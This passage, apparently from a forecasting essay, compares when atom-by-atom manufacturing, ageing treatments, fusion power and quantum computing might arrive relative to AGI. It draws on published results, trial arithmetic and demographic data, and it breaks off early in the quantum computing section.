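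The most ambitious recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes its method, which is to scatter tall, three-legged molecules over a silicon surface and hold a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool that can react with the chip. In that first paper, the molecules pulled single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

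The company then added carbon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C:

1. Voltage pulses strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. Another pulse removes an iodine atom that caps a pair of carbon atoms on the tool, which makes the carbon reactive.
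3. With the voltage off, the chip moves towards the tool and back again, going 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) further each time. The team takes an image after each attempt, until the image shows that the tool has changed.
4. As the chip pulls away, the bond between the carbon and the rest of the tool breaks, and the carbon pair settles across the two silicon atoms.
5. The chip moves over a fresh molecule, which takes a picture of the result and can add the next pair.

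The team placed a single carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73 (97%). Lengthening one pair into a chain of four carbons worked in 45 of 49 attempts (92%), and lengthening its neighbour in 27 of 32 (84%). The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of the same tool on silicon without the protective hydrogen. The tool left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The chemists then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to carve shapes about ten atoms in size. When an attempt left a stray silicon atom on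 the surface, they could go back and remove it.

These are a company's claims about its own technology, released as preprints before peer review. Everyone who wrote the June paper works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private. The researchers identify the structures by comparing images with simulations, which is normal in the field but leaves some room for error. Even so, they report failures as well as successes and give exact counts, which makes the papers more useful than most company announcements.

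If the results hold up, they counter part of Smalley's argument. The reactions take place in a vacuum without enzymes, and when one went wrong, the chemists changed the tool or the surface, as Drexler had recommended. But the list of reactions is still very short.

| | Drexler's calculations | CBN's results, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Enough to make diamond, metals and semiconductors | Adding carbon pairs; removing hydrogen or silicon |
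| Failures | About as rare as in a computer's switches | 3% to 16% of attempts at adding carbon; none in 163 at removing silicon |
| Speed | Over a million operations a second for each device | One attempt at a time, with repeated imaging |
| Largest product | Kilograms | 18 carbon atoms |

Small failure rates compound quickly. Multiplying CBN's four success rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing two four-carbon chains without a mistake. At 97% per step, a hundred steps would all succeed only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of building a million-step device perfectly, a machine could fail only about once in 1.4 million steps. A hundred successes out of a hundred can't demonstrate that reliability, because a tool that failed 3% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 tries. Error correction would relax the requirement a good deal, but it depends on detecting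 each error first, which CBN does by taking a picture.

### The throughput problem

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine placing one atom a second would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to build a gram, which is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. CBN's method is probably much slower than one atom a second, since every attempt involves several images.

| Machinery | Time to place a gram of carbon |
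|---|---|
| One device, one atom a second | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years |
| One device, a million atoms a second | 1.6 billion years |
| A trillion devices, one atom a second each | 1,600 years |
| A trillion devices, a million atoms a second each | 14 hours |

A useful factory needs both Drexler's speed and an enormous number of devices. Nobody could assemble a trillion nanoscale devices with microscopes, so other devices would have to build them. If one device could copy itself in 10,000 seconds, the doubling time Drexler calculated for whole factories, forty doublings would produce a trillion devices in under five days. Some bacteria copy themselves in about ten minutes, so self-copying molecular machinery can exist. But they do it in water, using enzymes and materials far softer than diamond.

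Nobody has built an artificial version. CBN's equipment isn't a small example of one, because a large microscope does all the positioning and each tool molecule deposits its carbon only once before the operator has to move to another.

With this pattern of growth, forecasters who tracked grams produced per year would also get almost no warning. Output would stay close to zero for decades and then could rise to kilograms within weeks of the first device that copied itself reliably. Tracking error rates and the number of different reactions would give them much more warning, and the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be surprised.

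### The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler has long preferred to start with biological molecules. Researchers would design DNA and proteins that assemble themselves into simple machines, use those machines to control where further reactions happen, and build stiffer machines from the products. Open Philanthropy found that Adam Marblestone and the physicist Richard Jones also thought this route was more promising. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with scanning probe microscopes, was more enthusiastic about using those.

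Throughput is much less of a problem on this route because trillions of copies of a structure can assemble at once in a test tube. Size is less of a problem too. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows a self-assembled biomolecular structure of about half a million atoms that was quick and cheap to make, whereas CBN's largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms. Protein design has also improved greatly since 2013, helped by AlphaFold and later programs.

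This approach doesn't let builders freely choose where reactions happen. The sequence of each piece determines its position, and the finished structures are floppy. Drexler has sketched an intermediate machine, a sort of 3D printer made of biological molecules that would work in liquid. Light signals would move its head in steps of about a nanometre, and the head would uncover reactive spots on a surface so that building blocks drifting past could attach there. Heat would shake the printer too much for it to position small molecules, so it would have to build a stiffer machine, which would then build an even stiffer one.

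As of 2022, nobody had shown a protein machine placing parts in this way, and doing so may be only the first stage. Jones doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones. He says it is completely unclear how anyone would make the transition, though he can't rule it out on technical grounds.

### Why the dates are judgements

For the mouse connectome, a forecaster can ask how fast the cost per neuron has to fall, but there is no similar curve for building things atom by atom. The number of atoms is a poor measure of progress because it fell from IBM's 35 xenon atoms in 1990 to CBN's 18 carbon atoms in 2026, although bonding carbon to silicon is far harder than sliding xenon around. Predicting a date therefore means judging whether the thing is possible and whether anyone will pay for it.

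The specialists disagree particularly about how much money would help. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists did not agree that the goal was feasible or how to reach it. He and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a think tank on the subject, thought a decade might be enough with substantial investment and an agreed route. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, but estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. The other specialists expected the technology to take longer than Drexler did. Drexler's decade has now passed without the investment his forecast assumed, so the forecast hasn't really been tested.

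CBN published hydrogen removal in December 2025 and an 18-atom carbon pattern in May 2026, which looks fast. But its patent on the method dates from 2023, and the work began even earlier, so the gap between the two papers is a poor measure of its pace.

A researcher with a relevant doctorate made the most detailed forecast in 2022, after roughly nine months of working time on the question. The researcher gave a 20% to 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, and a 5% to 25% chance that Drexler-style factories meeting the $1,000-a-kilogram standard are possible. If advanced nanotechnology is possible, the median date is 2110. The researcher guessed that the field had come 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so a median of 2110 implies a large acceleration.

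The forecast for 2040 is the most useful part for judging the order of arrival. It gives a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by then and before transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). The chance that it arrives by 2040 but after transformative AI is about 3%, the product of three guesses: 16% for such AI by 2040, 50% for nanotechnology being feasible, and 40% for AI then developing it in time.

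The 16% now looks low. Metaculus forecasters give about a 75% chance of a "general AI system" before October 2036. This isn't the same as transformative AI, but replacing 16% with 75% would raise the product from 3% to 15%. The 1% to 2% would shrink, because people would have fewer years to finish first. Earlier AI therefore makes nanotechnology more likely by 2040 but less likely to come before AGI.

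The researcher called the figures "very made up". A critic thought even 1% to 2% astonishingly high and proposed less than 1 in 10,000, because no existing programme leads to the goal and neither profit nor an arms race is driving one. Few other estimates exist. Open Philanthropy's review relied heavily on Drexler, and the reviewer had once worked with him. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) criticises both advocates of the technology and people worried about its dangers for dwelling on speculative scenarios. Nearly all these estimates imply that the technology will not arrive soon, and a sensible forecaster would put more weight on that than on any of the numbers.

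### Is design the bottleneck?

The difficulty of designing a nanofactory is a reason to expect AGI first, but it isn't proof. Some people conclude that AGI must come first because the design is beyond human engineers, but the number of parts makes this argument sound more convincing than it is. To build a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each placing a million atoms a second, but nearly all of them could be copies of a few designs. Stiff machines may also be easier to model than floppy proteins, so specialised software like AlphaFold might be enough to design them.

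Design could still be what is holding the field back, even though Drexler published designs in 1992. His are mostly for machines that only another such machine could build. Nobody has a chain of intermediate devices in which each can make the next, and finding that chain is design work too. A small change to one molecule in CBN's tool produced 163 successes in a row, which shows how much good design can matter even now.

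The same experiments show why thinking alone would not be enough. When the chip pulls away, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the chip has to break. The carbon nearly always stayed on the chip, even though Cowie and colleagues calculated that its bond to the tool was about 1% stronger. A more accurate calculation might have predicted this, but somebody would still have needed the experiment to know which calculation to trust.

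Each such experiment probably takes only hours or days, so serial time is a fairly small obstacle. An AGI with many microscopes could work through designs quickly if a route exists. People could use the same approach before AGI, but they would start from 18 atoms and have little money. They could well build a three-dimensional structure of a hundred placed atoms before AGI. A factory that produces kilograms is less likely to come before AGI than the human connectome is, because scientists know the steps for the connectome.

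## Animal experiments, trials and death rates: curing ageing

A biologist who gives mice a drug against ageing has to wait up to four years for a full result, and the same experiment in people would take decades. Serial time is therefore a much bigger obstacle to curing ageing than to building things atom by atom, though how much bigger depends on what counts as a cure.

### What counts as a cure

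From about the age of 30, a person's chance of dying within the next year doubles roughly every eight years. "Curing ageing" can mean any of four changes to this pattern:

- Slowing ageing. The risk of death rises later or less steeply, but everyone still ages.
- Reversing some of it. A treatment makes an old tissue, or an old person, work more like a younger one.
- Longevity escape velocity. Remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year each year, so people who keep getting the newest treatments stay ahead of ageing.
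- Ending age-related death. The risk of death stops rising with age.

If age-related death ended, accidents, infections and other hazards would still eventually kill everyone. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* that if people kept the death rate of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, half of them would still be alive after 1,759 years.

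Escape velocity requires less progress at any one time, because each treatment only has to keep people alive until the next one. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued that a modest gain, such as a 30% longer life, would probably lead to much larger ones.

Forecasters have used two very different tests of escape velocity. Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) requires a sustained rise in one country's life expectancy of at least a year per year. A country can achieve that for a while without any progress against ageing, as Rwanda did in the 2000s when it recovered from genocide and brought AIDS under control. A good question has to exclude such recoveries.

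The other test requires that more than half of the 70-year-olds who take a therapy within five years of its development still be alive 50 years later. The milestone is dated to the day a human first receives the therapy. If somebody gave the right treatment to a volunteer in 2026, the milestone would have come in 2026, but nobody could confirm it until around 2080. A forecaster comparing the milestone with AGI has to decide which of those dates to use.

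### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

The best animal evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Three laboratories test each drug separately on genetically varied mice of both sexes, so a result is less likely to depend on one strain or one laboratory. They use enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and they publish failures as well as successes.

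*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that 14 drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent rejection, had the largest effect of any single drug, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug, brought the gain in males to 29%. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* reports that the combination did no better than rapamycin alone in females.

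Treatment can still help when it starts late in life. Rapamycin first given to mice at 20 months, when they were already old, increased median lifespan by 11% in males and 15% in females, according to *Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan*. This is encouraging for people who are already middle-aged.

Nine of the 14 treatments work only in male mice, and nobody knows why. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for all three drugs. If a drug can work in male mice but not in females, it could easily fail to work in people.

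The gains are also larger for typical mice than for the longest-lived ones. In one trial of rapamycin with metformin, another diabetes drug, median lifespan in females rose from 873 to 1,079 days, or 24%. The age by which 90% had died rose by 17%, and the longest-lived mouse was in the untreated group, according to Jackson Laboratory's *ITP survival analysis*. One mouse is weak evidence, because a larger group is more likely to contain the longest-lived animal. But the smaller gain at the 90% mark suggests the drugs helped more mice reach old age without raising the limit of lifespan by as much.

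A 26% increase would extend an 80-year human life to about 101 years. That would be an enormous medical advance, but escape velocity requires another gain of the same size about every 20 years. Mice may also be a poor guide to the size of the effect in humans. Eating about 30% less lengthens life in many strains of mice and rats, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that it did.

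Finding more drugs is slow because most candidates fail. Fewer than 20% of the drugs that experts suggest to the programme lengthen life, and Austad and colleagues see no evidence yet that language models choose better. Each lifespan study costs $100,000 to $300,000 and takes three to four years, even when many run at once.

### Combining treatments, and making cells younger

De Grey's LEV Foundation hopes to get larger effects by repairing several kinds of damage together. It aims to start treatment at 18 months in mice that normally live 30 months, and to add 12 months to both their average and maximum lifespan, which would double the time they have left.

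The foundation's first study used 1,000 mice and four treatments: a drug meant to kill worn-out cells, a gene therapy to lengthen the ends of chromosomes, blood stem cells from young donors, and rapamycin. The last mouse died in February 2025. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the result a "qualified win". Average lifespan rose, but the oldest survivors did not live radically longer. All four treatments together did better than rapamycin alone in males for most of the study, but in females rapamycin alone did nearly as well.

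Females that got everything except rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for about a year, then died off quickly until their survival was no better than the control group's. The foundation thinks damage built up again after a single round of treatment. That is plausible, but only a study with repeated doses could test it. The foundation has designed one with 2,000 mice and eight treatments, which needs about $5 million. The first study took two years, so a second that started in early 2027 would probably produce results in 2029. Turning a success into a treatment for people would then take much longer.

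One of the eight treatments is partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Activating some of those genes for a limited time seems to restore a younger pattern of gene activity without changing the cell's type. If the process goes too far, it can cause cancer.

In the best-known lifespan experiment, reported in 2024, the company Rejuvenate Bio gave three of the genes to mice about 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived a median of roughly 18 more weeks, compared with 9 for the controls. Remaining life doubled, but total lifespan rose by only about 7%, because the mice were near death when treatment began. The experiment was small, and the company had a product to develop. The result suggests that very old animals can still benefit, but the evidence for rapamycin is much stronger.

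### What has reached people

No drug is known to slow ageing in humans, and most trials so far have been small studies of safety or of markers in the blood. The main proposal for a larger trial is TAME, which would test whether metformin delays the diseases of old age. Its organisers agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to measure whether participants develop any of several common late-life illnesses. After nearly a decade, nobody has provided the roughly $50 million it needs. Metformin is out of patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company stands to profit.

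Metformin may also be the wrong drug to test. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* reports that in the Interventions Testing Program, metformin raised median lifespan by 7% in male mice, which could easily have been chance, and did not raise it in females. Austad and colleagues say that scientists choosing a drug today might well pick another. A trial that takes years can therefore end up testing a drug that researchers no longer favour.

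Dogs may provide the next good evidence about rapamycin. An ongoing trial in pet dogs has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. Dogs live in the same homes as people and get many of the same diseases, so a clear success would be better evidence about humans than another mouse study.

Human trials of reprogramming have only just begun. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a trial of ER-100, a gene therapy from Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded (Fortune, 2026). On 9 June Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the first participant had received it. ER-100 delivers three of Yamanaka's genes to damaged nerve cells in the eye, in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, though the company will also measure vision.

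A good result would be evidence that doctors can reverse some ageing in one tissue, but it would not show that anyone will live longer. The eye is an easier place to start than the whole body because doctors can treat it directly and keep most of the therapy there.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

If the risk of dying doubles every eight years, the death rate at adult age *x* is

*h*(*x*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*x*/8)

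where *h*₀ sets the overall level. Halving this gives *h*₀ × 2^((*x* − 8)/8), which is the original rate of someone eight years younger. So halving death rates at every age moves the whole curve eight years later and adds about eight years to life expectancy.

Someone who is already old gains less. If death rates halved, a Japanese man of 80 would have roughly the prospects of a man of 72 today. Based on the life tables in *Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults*, his remaining life expectancy would rise by just over five years, from 9.3 to about 14.7.

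For life expectancy to rise by a year every year, the curve of death rates by age must shift one year older each year. This requires death rates at every age to halve every eight years, a fall of about 8.3% a year. No healthy country has sustained anything close to this over a long period.

| | Yearly gain in life expectancy | Time for death rates to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Escape velocity | 365 days | 8 years |
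| Women in the record-holding country, 160 years to about 2000 | About 91 days | 32 years |
| Men in Western Europe, 2018–19 | 55 days | 53 years |
| Women in Western Europe, 2018–19 | 35 days | 83 years |

The gains in the lower rows come from *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026). The halving times follow from the eight-year rule and make past progress against ageing look faster than it was, because much of the earlier gain came from saving children. Progress among the old was slower. A Swedish woman of 65 could expect to live another 10.62 years in 1840 and 21.15 in 2010, an average gain of 23 days a year (Vaupel and Rau, 2013, *Research versus Rhetoric*).

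The test with treated 70-year-olds is even harder than it sounds, because stopping ageing may not be enough to pass it. For half of a group to survive 50 years, its death rate has to average less than 1.4% a year. If untreated 70-year-olds die at 2% a year, a drug that stopped their ageing would leave only 36% of them alive at 120. To pass, the therapy would have to lower their death rate to that of people about four years younger and keep it there for 50 years.

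For comparison, *A new blue zone* describes Bolotana, a Sardinian town where women live exceptionally long lives. At 2021–2025 death rates, 13.8% of its 70-year-old women would reach 100. That is more than three times the proportion in the United States, but the test requires over 50% to reach 120.

### The dispute over limits

In October 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published the best-known recent case against expecting much longer lives. They found that in countries with high life expectancy, average lifespans kept rising between 1990 and 2019, but more slowly, while the maximum lifespan did not change. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless somebody can slow biological ageing.

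The biologist William Mair accepts their description of the past but not the pessimism people may take from it. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), he points out that nobody was trying to slow ageing during those years. Medicine was preventing early deaths, so the data can't show what targeting ageing itself would do. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied in the same journal. They agree that progress will be difficult but argue that demographers should not ignore more optimistic scenarios (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues*, 2024).

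Bonnet and colleagues offer the optimists some better evidence. They divided Western Europe into 450 regions and found that the slowdown was much worse in places that were already behind. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, men gained 96 days a year in the 2010s and women 48, which roughly matched or exceeded the gains of earlier decades. So these regions had not reached a ceiling by 2019. But even the men's gain was only about a quarter of the 365 days a year needed for escape velocity.

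*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born from 1939 to 2000, with no birth year averaging 100.

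More than half of that slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that preventing the rest would barely change the average. Even doubling the predicted pace of progress at every age did not restore the old trend. However, the forecast is based on past medical progress, and the paper mentions that treatments for ageing itself could change it.

Olshansky's view also fits the pattern of death rates across countries, which differ widely in middle age but converge at about 95 to 100. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, found that the age at which the rates converge has hardly changed in more than three decades. The progress that helped people reach 90 seems to have done little to help them live longer after that.

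### How long a trial would take

A trial's ability to detect a change in survival depends mainly on how many participants die. If half of them get the drug, a standard formula gives the number of deaths needed:

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *HR*)²

*HR* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

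For a drug that cuts deaths by 20%, *HR* is 0.8 and the required number of deaths is about 630. Suppose 10,000 people take part, and those without the drug die at 2% a year. About 180 people would die each year across both groups, so the trial would take three to four years, plus recruitment time. By the eight-year rule, the drug would add about 2.6 years of life.

A more effective drug is much easier to detect. A trial would need only 65 deaths to detect a halving of death rates, and the same 10,000 people would reach that number in about five months if the drug worked immediately. This supports Amodei's point that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work.

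But five months of lower death rates would not show that the benefit lasts. The female mice that kept up with the best groups for a year and then died off would have looked like a success in a short trial. If a treatment stopped ageing at 70, 2% of those who took it would still be dying each year at 80, compared with about 4.8% without it. Most scientists would probably be convinced by then that the treatment slowed ageing. Confirming that the treated people would reach 120 would take the full 50 years, because something that rarely kills anyone at 80 might kill most people at 105.

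### Measuring something sooner than death

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters. It works when a drug's effect on the measurement reliably predicts its effect on that outcome. Researchers testing HIV drugs, for example, can rely on measurements of the virus in the blood taken within weeks, because drugs that keep it low also prevent AIDS and death.

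A measurement can predict death very well and still fail as a surrogate. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a later trial, 63 of about 750 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of about 750 given a placebo. In 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, which greatly raised "good" cholesterol, because more people died taking it than without it. In both cases the drugs changed the measurement as intended but did harm in some other way.

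For ageing, the usual candidates are "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from other traits. Austad and colleagues compare these clocks to a car's odometer, because researchers need two readings, years apart, to see how fast someone is ageing. They propose looking for a speedometer instead. They report that at least ten kinds of slow-ageing mice share changes in fat, muscle, liver and brain. A test based on these changes could screen drugs about four times faster than a lifespan study, at a twentieth of the cost. Most of the evidence comes from one research group and one stock of mice.

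The review also describes a machine-learning model that predicts longer life from molecules in the blood. Researchers trained it on untreated mice and mice given four life-extending treatments, then tested it on a fifth treatment. It worked for all five in males. But when they applied it to females, it also predicted longer lives for mice on two drugs that do not lengthen female lives. The review takes this as a sign that the sexes share some of the same chemical changes. This is a serious failure for a surrogate endpoint, because a company relying on the test would have taken two ineffective drugs forward.

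Validating a surrogate in people is partly circular, because it requires some treatments known to slow human ageing and some known not to, and researchers have none of the first kind. Austad and colleagues suggest starting by taking blood samples from several hundred adults aged 55 or 60 and testing the same people again ten years later. Without a validated surrogate, the first successful drug will probably need a long trial that counts illnesses or deaths. Later drugs could be tested much faster if that trial shows which measurements to trust.

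### Why some people expect success soon

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could make a century of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and double the human lifespan to about 150 in that time. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He also points to drugs that lengthen the lives of rats and to turtles that live 200 years. He thinks that people who can live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", where further advances keep extending their lives, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

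Others give dates that don't depend on Amodei's kind of AI arriving first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people who look after their health diligently to reach escape velocity around 2030. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes how he takes many pills in the hope of living to see the next stage of medicine. In 2021 de Grey gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

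The comparison with the twentieth century is the weakest part of Amodei's case. He acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, but says the size of the change has a precedent. That is true of the years of life gained, but not of the fall in death rates required. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 by lowering death rates at every age would require them to fall more than 600-fold. Slowing ageing from the age of 30 would be a more realistic route. If the risk of dying doubled every 16 years instead of every 8, starting from the Swiss death rate at 30, life expectancy would be about 125. Reaching 150 would require a doubling time of about 22 years, and no treatment has come anywhere near that in a person.

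Efimov and colleagues estimate how long people would live if medicine fixed every cause of ageing except mutations in the body's cells. In their model, mutations slowly kill brain and heart cells, which the body hardly replaces, until one of those organs fails. This gives a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years. The result depends on rough guesses about how often a mutation kills a cell and how many cells an organ can lose, and it assumes that nobody learns to replace lost cells. Still, it suggests that even a median of 150 years would require fixing nearly every other cause of ageing.

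Olshansky and the optimists could all accept that radical life extension requires slowing or reversing ageing itself. They disagree about whether anyone will soon find a treatment that does this in people. Demographers extrapolate from death rates under medicine that did not slow ageing, so they see no sign of such a treatment. De Grey thinks the damage of ageing falls into a manageable number of types that doctors could repair without understanding all of metabolism. Amodei expects AI to find treatments, and he guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable marker of human ageing. If that marker exists and AI can identify it from existing data, experiments that now take decades could take months. But if validating it takes a decade of follow-up, most of the 5 to 10 years he forecasts would pass before the best trials began.

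The mouse results suggest that ageing can be slowed, but slowing it enough will probably take a long time, judging by the demographic data. Of the four goals, reversing some ageing in a single tissue has the best chance of coming before AGI, since the eye trial is already under way. A drug that slows human ageing a little could also come first if AGI takes until 2050 and somebody pays for the trial. If a 10,000-person study of rapamycin began in 2028, results would be very unlikely before 2032, which is later than the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system".

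A whole country is much less likely to reach longevity escape velocity before AGI. Life expectancy would have to rise at least four times as fast as it does now, even in the leading regions, and the treatments would have to reach most of the population. Ending age-related death is less likely still, because it would take a treatment for every part of the body that wears out.

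## Project schedules: fusion power, quantum computers, superconductors and people on Mars

Fusion engineers have a construction schedule with dates for individual steel parts, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they built. Quantum computing companies publish roadmaps, and the orbits of Earth and Mars limit when a crew can leave. Nobody has a schedule for building a nanofactory, curing ageing or finding a room-temperature superconductor, but laboratories can sometimes check a claimed superconductor within weeks.

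### Fusion power

A fusion reactor releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. "Net energy" can mean either scientific or engineering breakeven. A reactor reaches scientific breakeven when the fuel releases more energy than the heating system delivers to it. Physicists call the ratio of these two energies Q, or target gain when lasers do the heating. Engineering breakeven is much harder, because the plant has to generate more electricity than all its equipment uses.

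The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, passed scientific breakeven on 5 December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a tiny fuel capsule that released 3.15. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target* reports that a shot of 2.08 megajoules in April 2025 released 8.6, a gain of 4.1. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot returned only about 3% of the energy used, as heat. A power plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, whereas NIF fires a few times a day at most. A forecast question about "net energy from fusion" might therefore have closed in 2022 or stay open for decades, depending on how it defines net energy.

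ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, will use magnets to hold the fuel in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) gives the earlier target dates for first plasma, which were 2018 when construction began in 2010 and 2025 after ITER's council revised the schedule in 2016. The 2024 schedule has experiments starting in 2034. The planned start of operation was therefore eight years away in 2010, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024.

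That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2034 machine will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. Experiments with deuterium and tritium have slipped by only four years since 2016, to 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Manufacturing faults caused part of the delay. After tests in 2021 found a leak, engineers traced it to cracks in cooling pipes and had to remove an installed section of the reactor for repair. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. Assembly has gone better lately, with six of the nine sections in place and the last expected in mid-2027, about half a year early.

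The private reactor nearest to a test is SPARC, a smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is assembling in Massachusetts. It relies on stronger magnets made with superconducting tape that works at higher temperatures than older superconductors. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) argues that a machine designed for a Q above 10 has plenty of room to exceed 1. CFS has tested 13 of the main magnets and found them nearly identical, which removes the reviewers' main worry.

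In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expected to finish its SPARC fusion device in 2025. In August 2026 it said operation would begin "in coming months", and in September its chief scientist said it would begin in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* reports that the company also wants to reach scientific breakeven in 2027. That would leave at most a year to get from first plasma to full-power pulses. Even if CFS needs until 2029 to reach breakeven, that would be before November 2030, the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system".

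No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed. CFS plans to connect its first power plant, with about 400 megawatts of net output, in the early 2030s. Helion, another private company, has promised electricity to Microsoft by 2028. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, rules out a fusion plant on the grid within five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*. Neither side is neutral, since Bécoulet works for the slow public project and the companies have investors to attract. But the companies have more to prove, including that a reactor can run for months and make its own tritium.

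AI could help with the physics. The NIF team used computer models to find that sharp boundaries in the capsule's tungsten layer were mixing the shell into the fuel. Smoothing those boundaries increased the number of neutrons released by a factor of up to 2.2 with no extra laser energy, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). Better software could do more of this and help operators control a plasma. It would help less with construction, which is limited mostly by how fast parts can be made and assembled. Europe's five sections of ITER's chamber took more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welding. The European agency in charge did use AI, to cross-check data from the factories.

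### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits are fragile, and even in good machines about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Engineers therefore spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical ones. They repeatedly check whether the physical qubits still fit the expected pattern, which exposes errors without disturbing the stored information.

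Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system, would be a good test of whether a quantum computing project is complete. The public key contains a 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time, but the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the primes. The main difficulty for forecasters is that an intelligence agency might succeed in secret.

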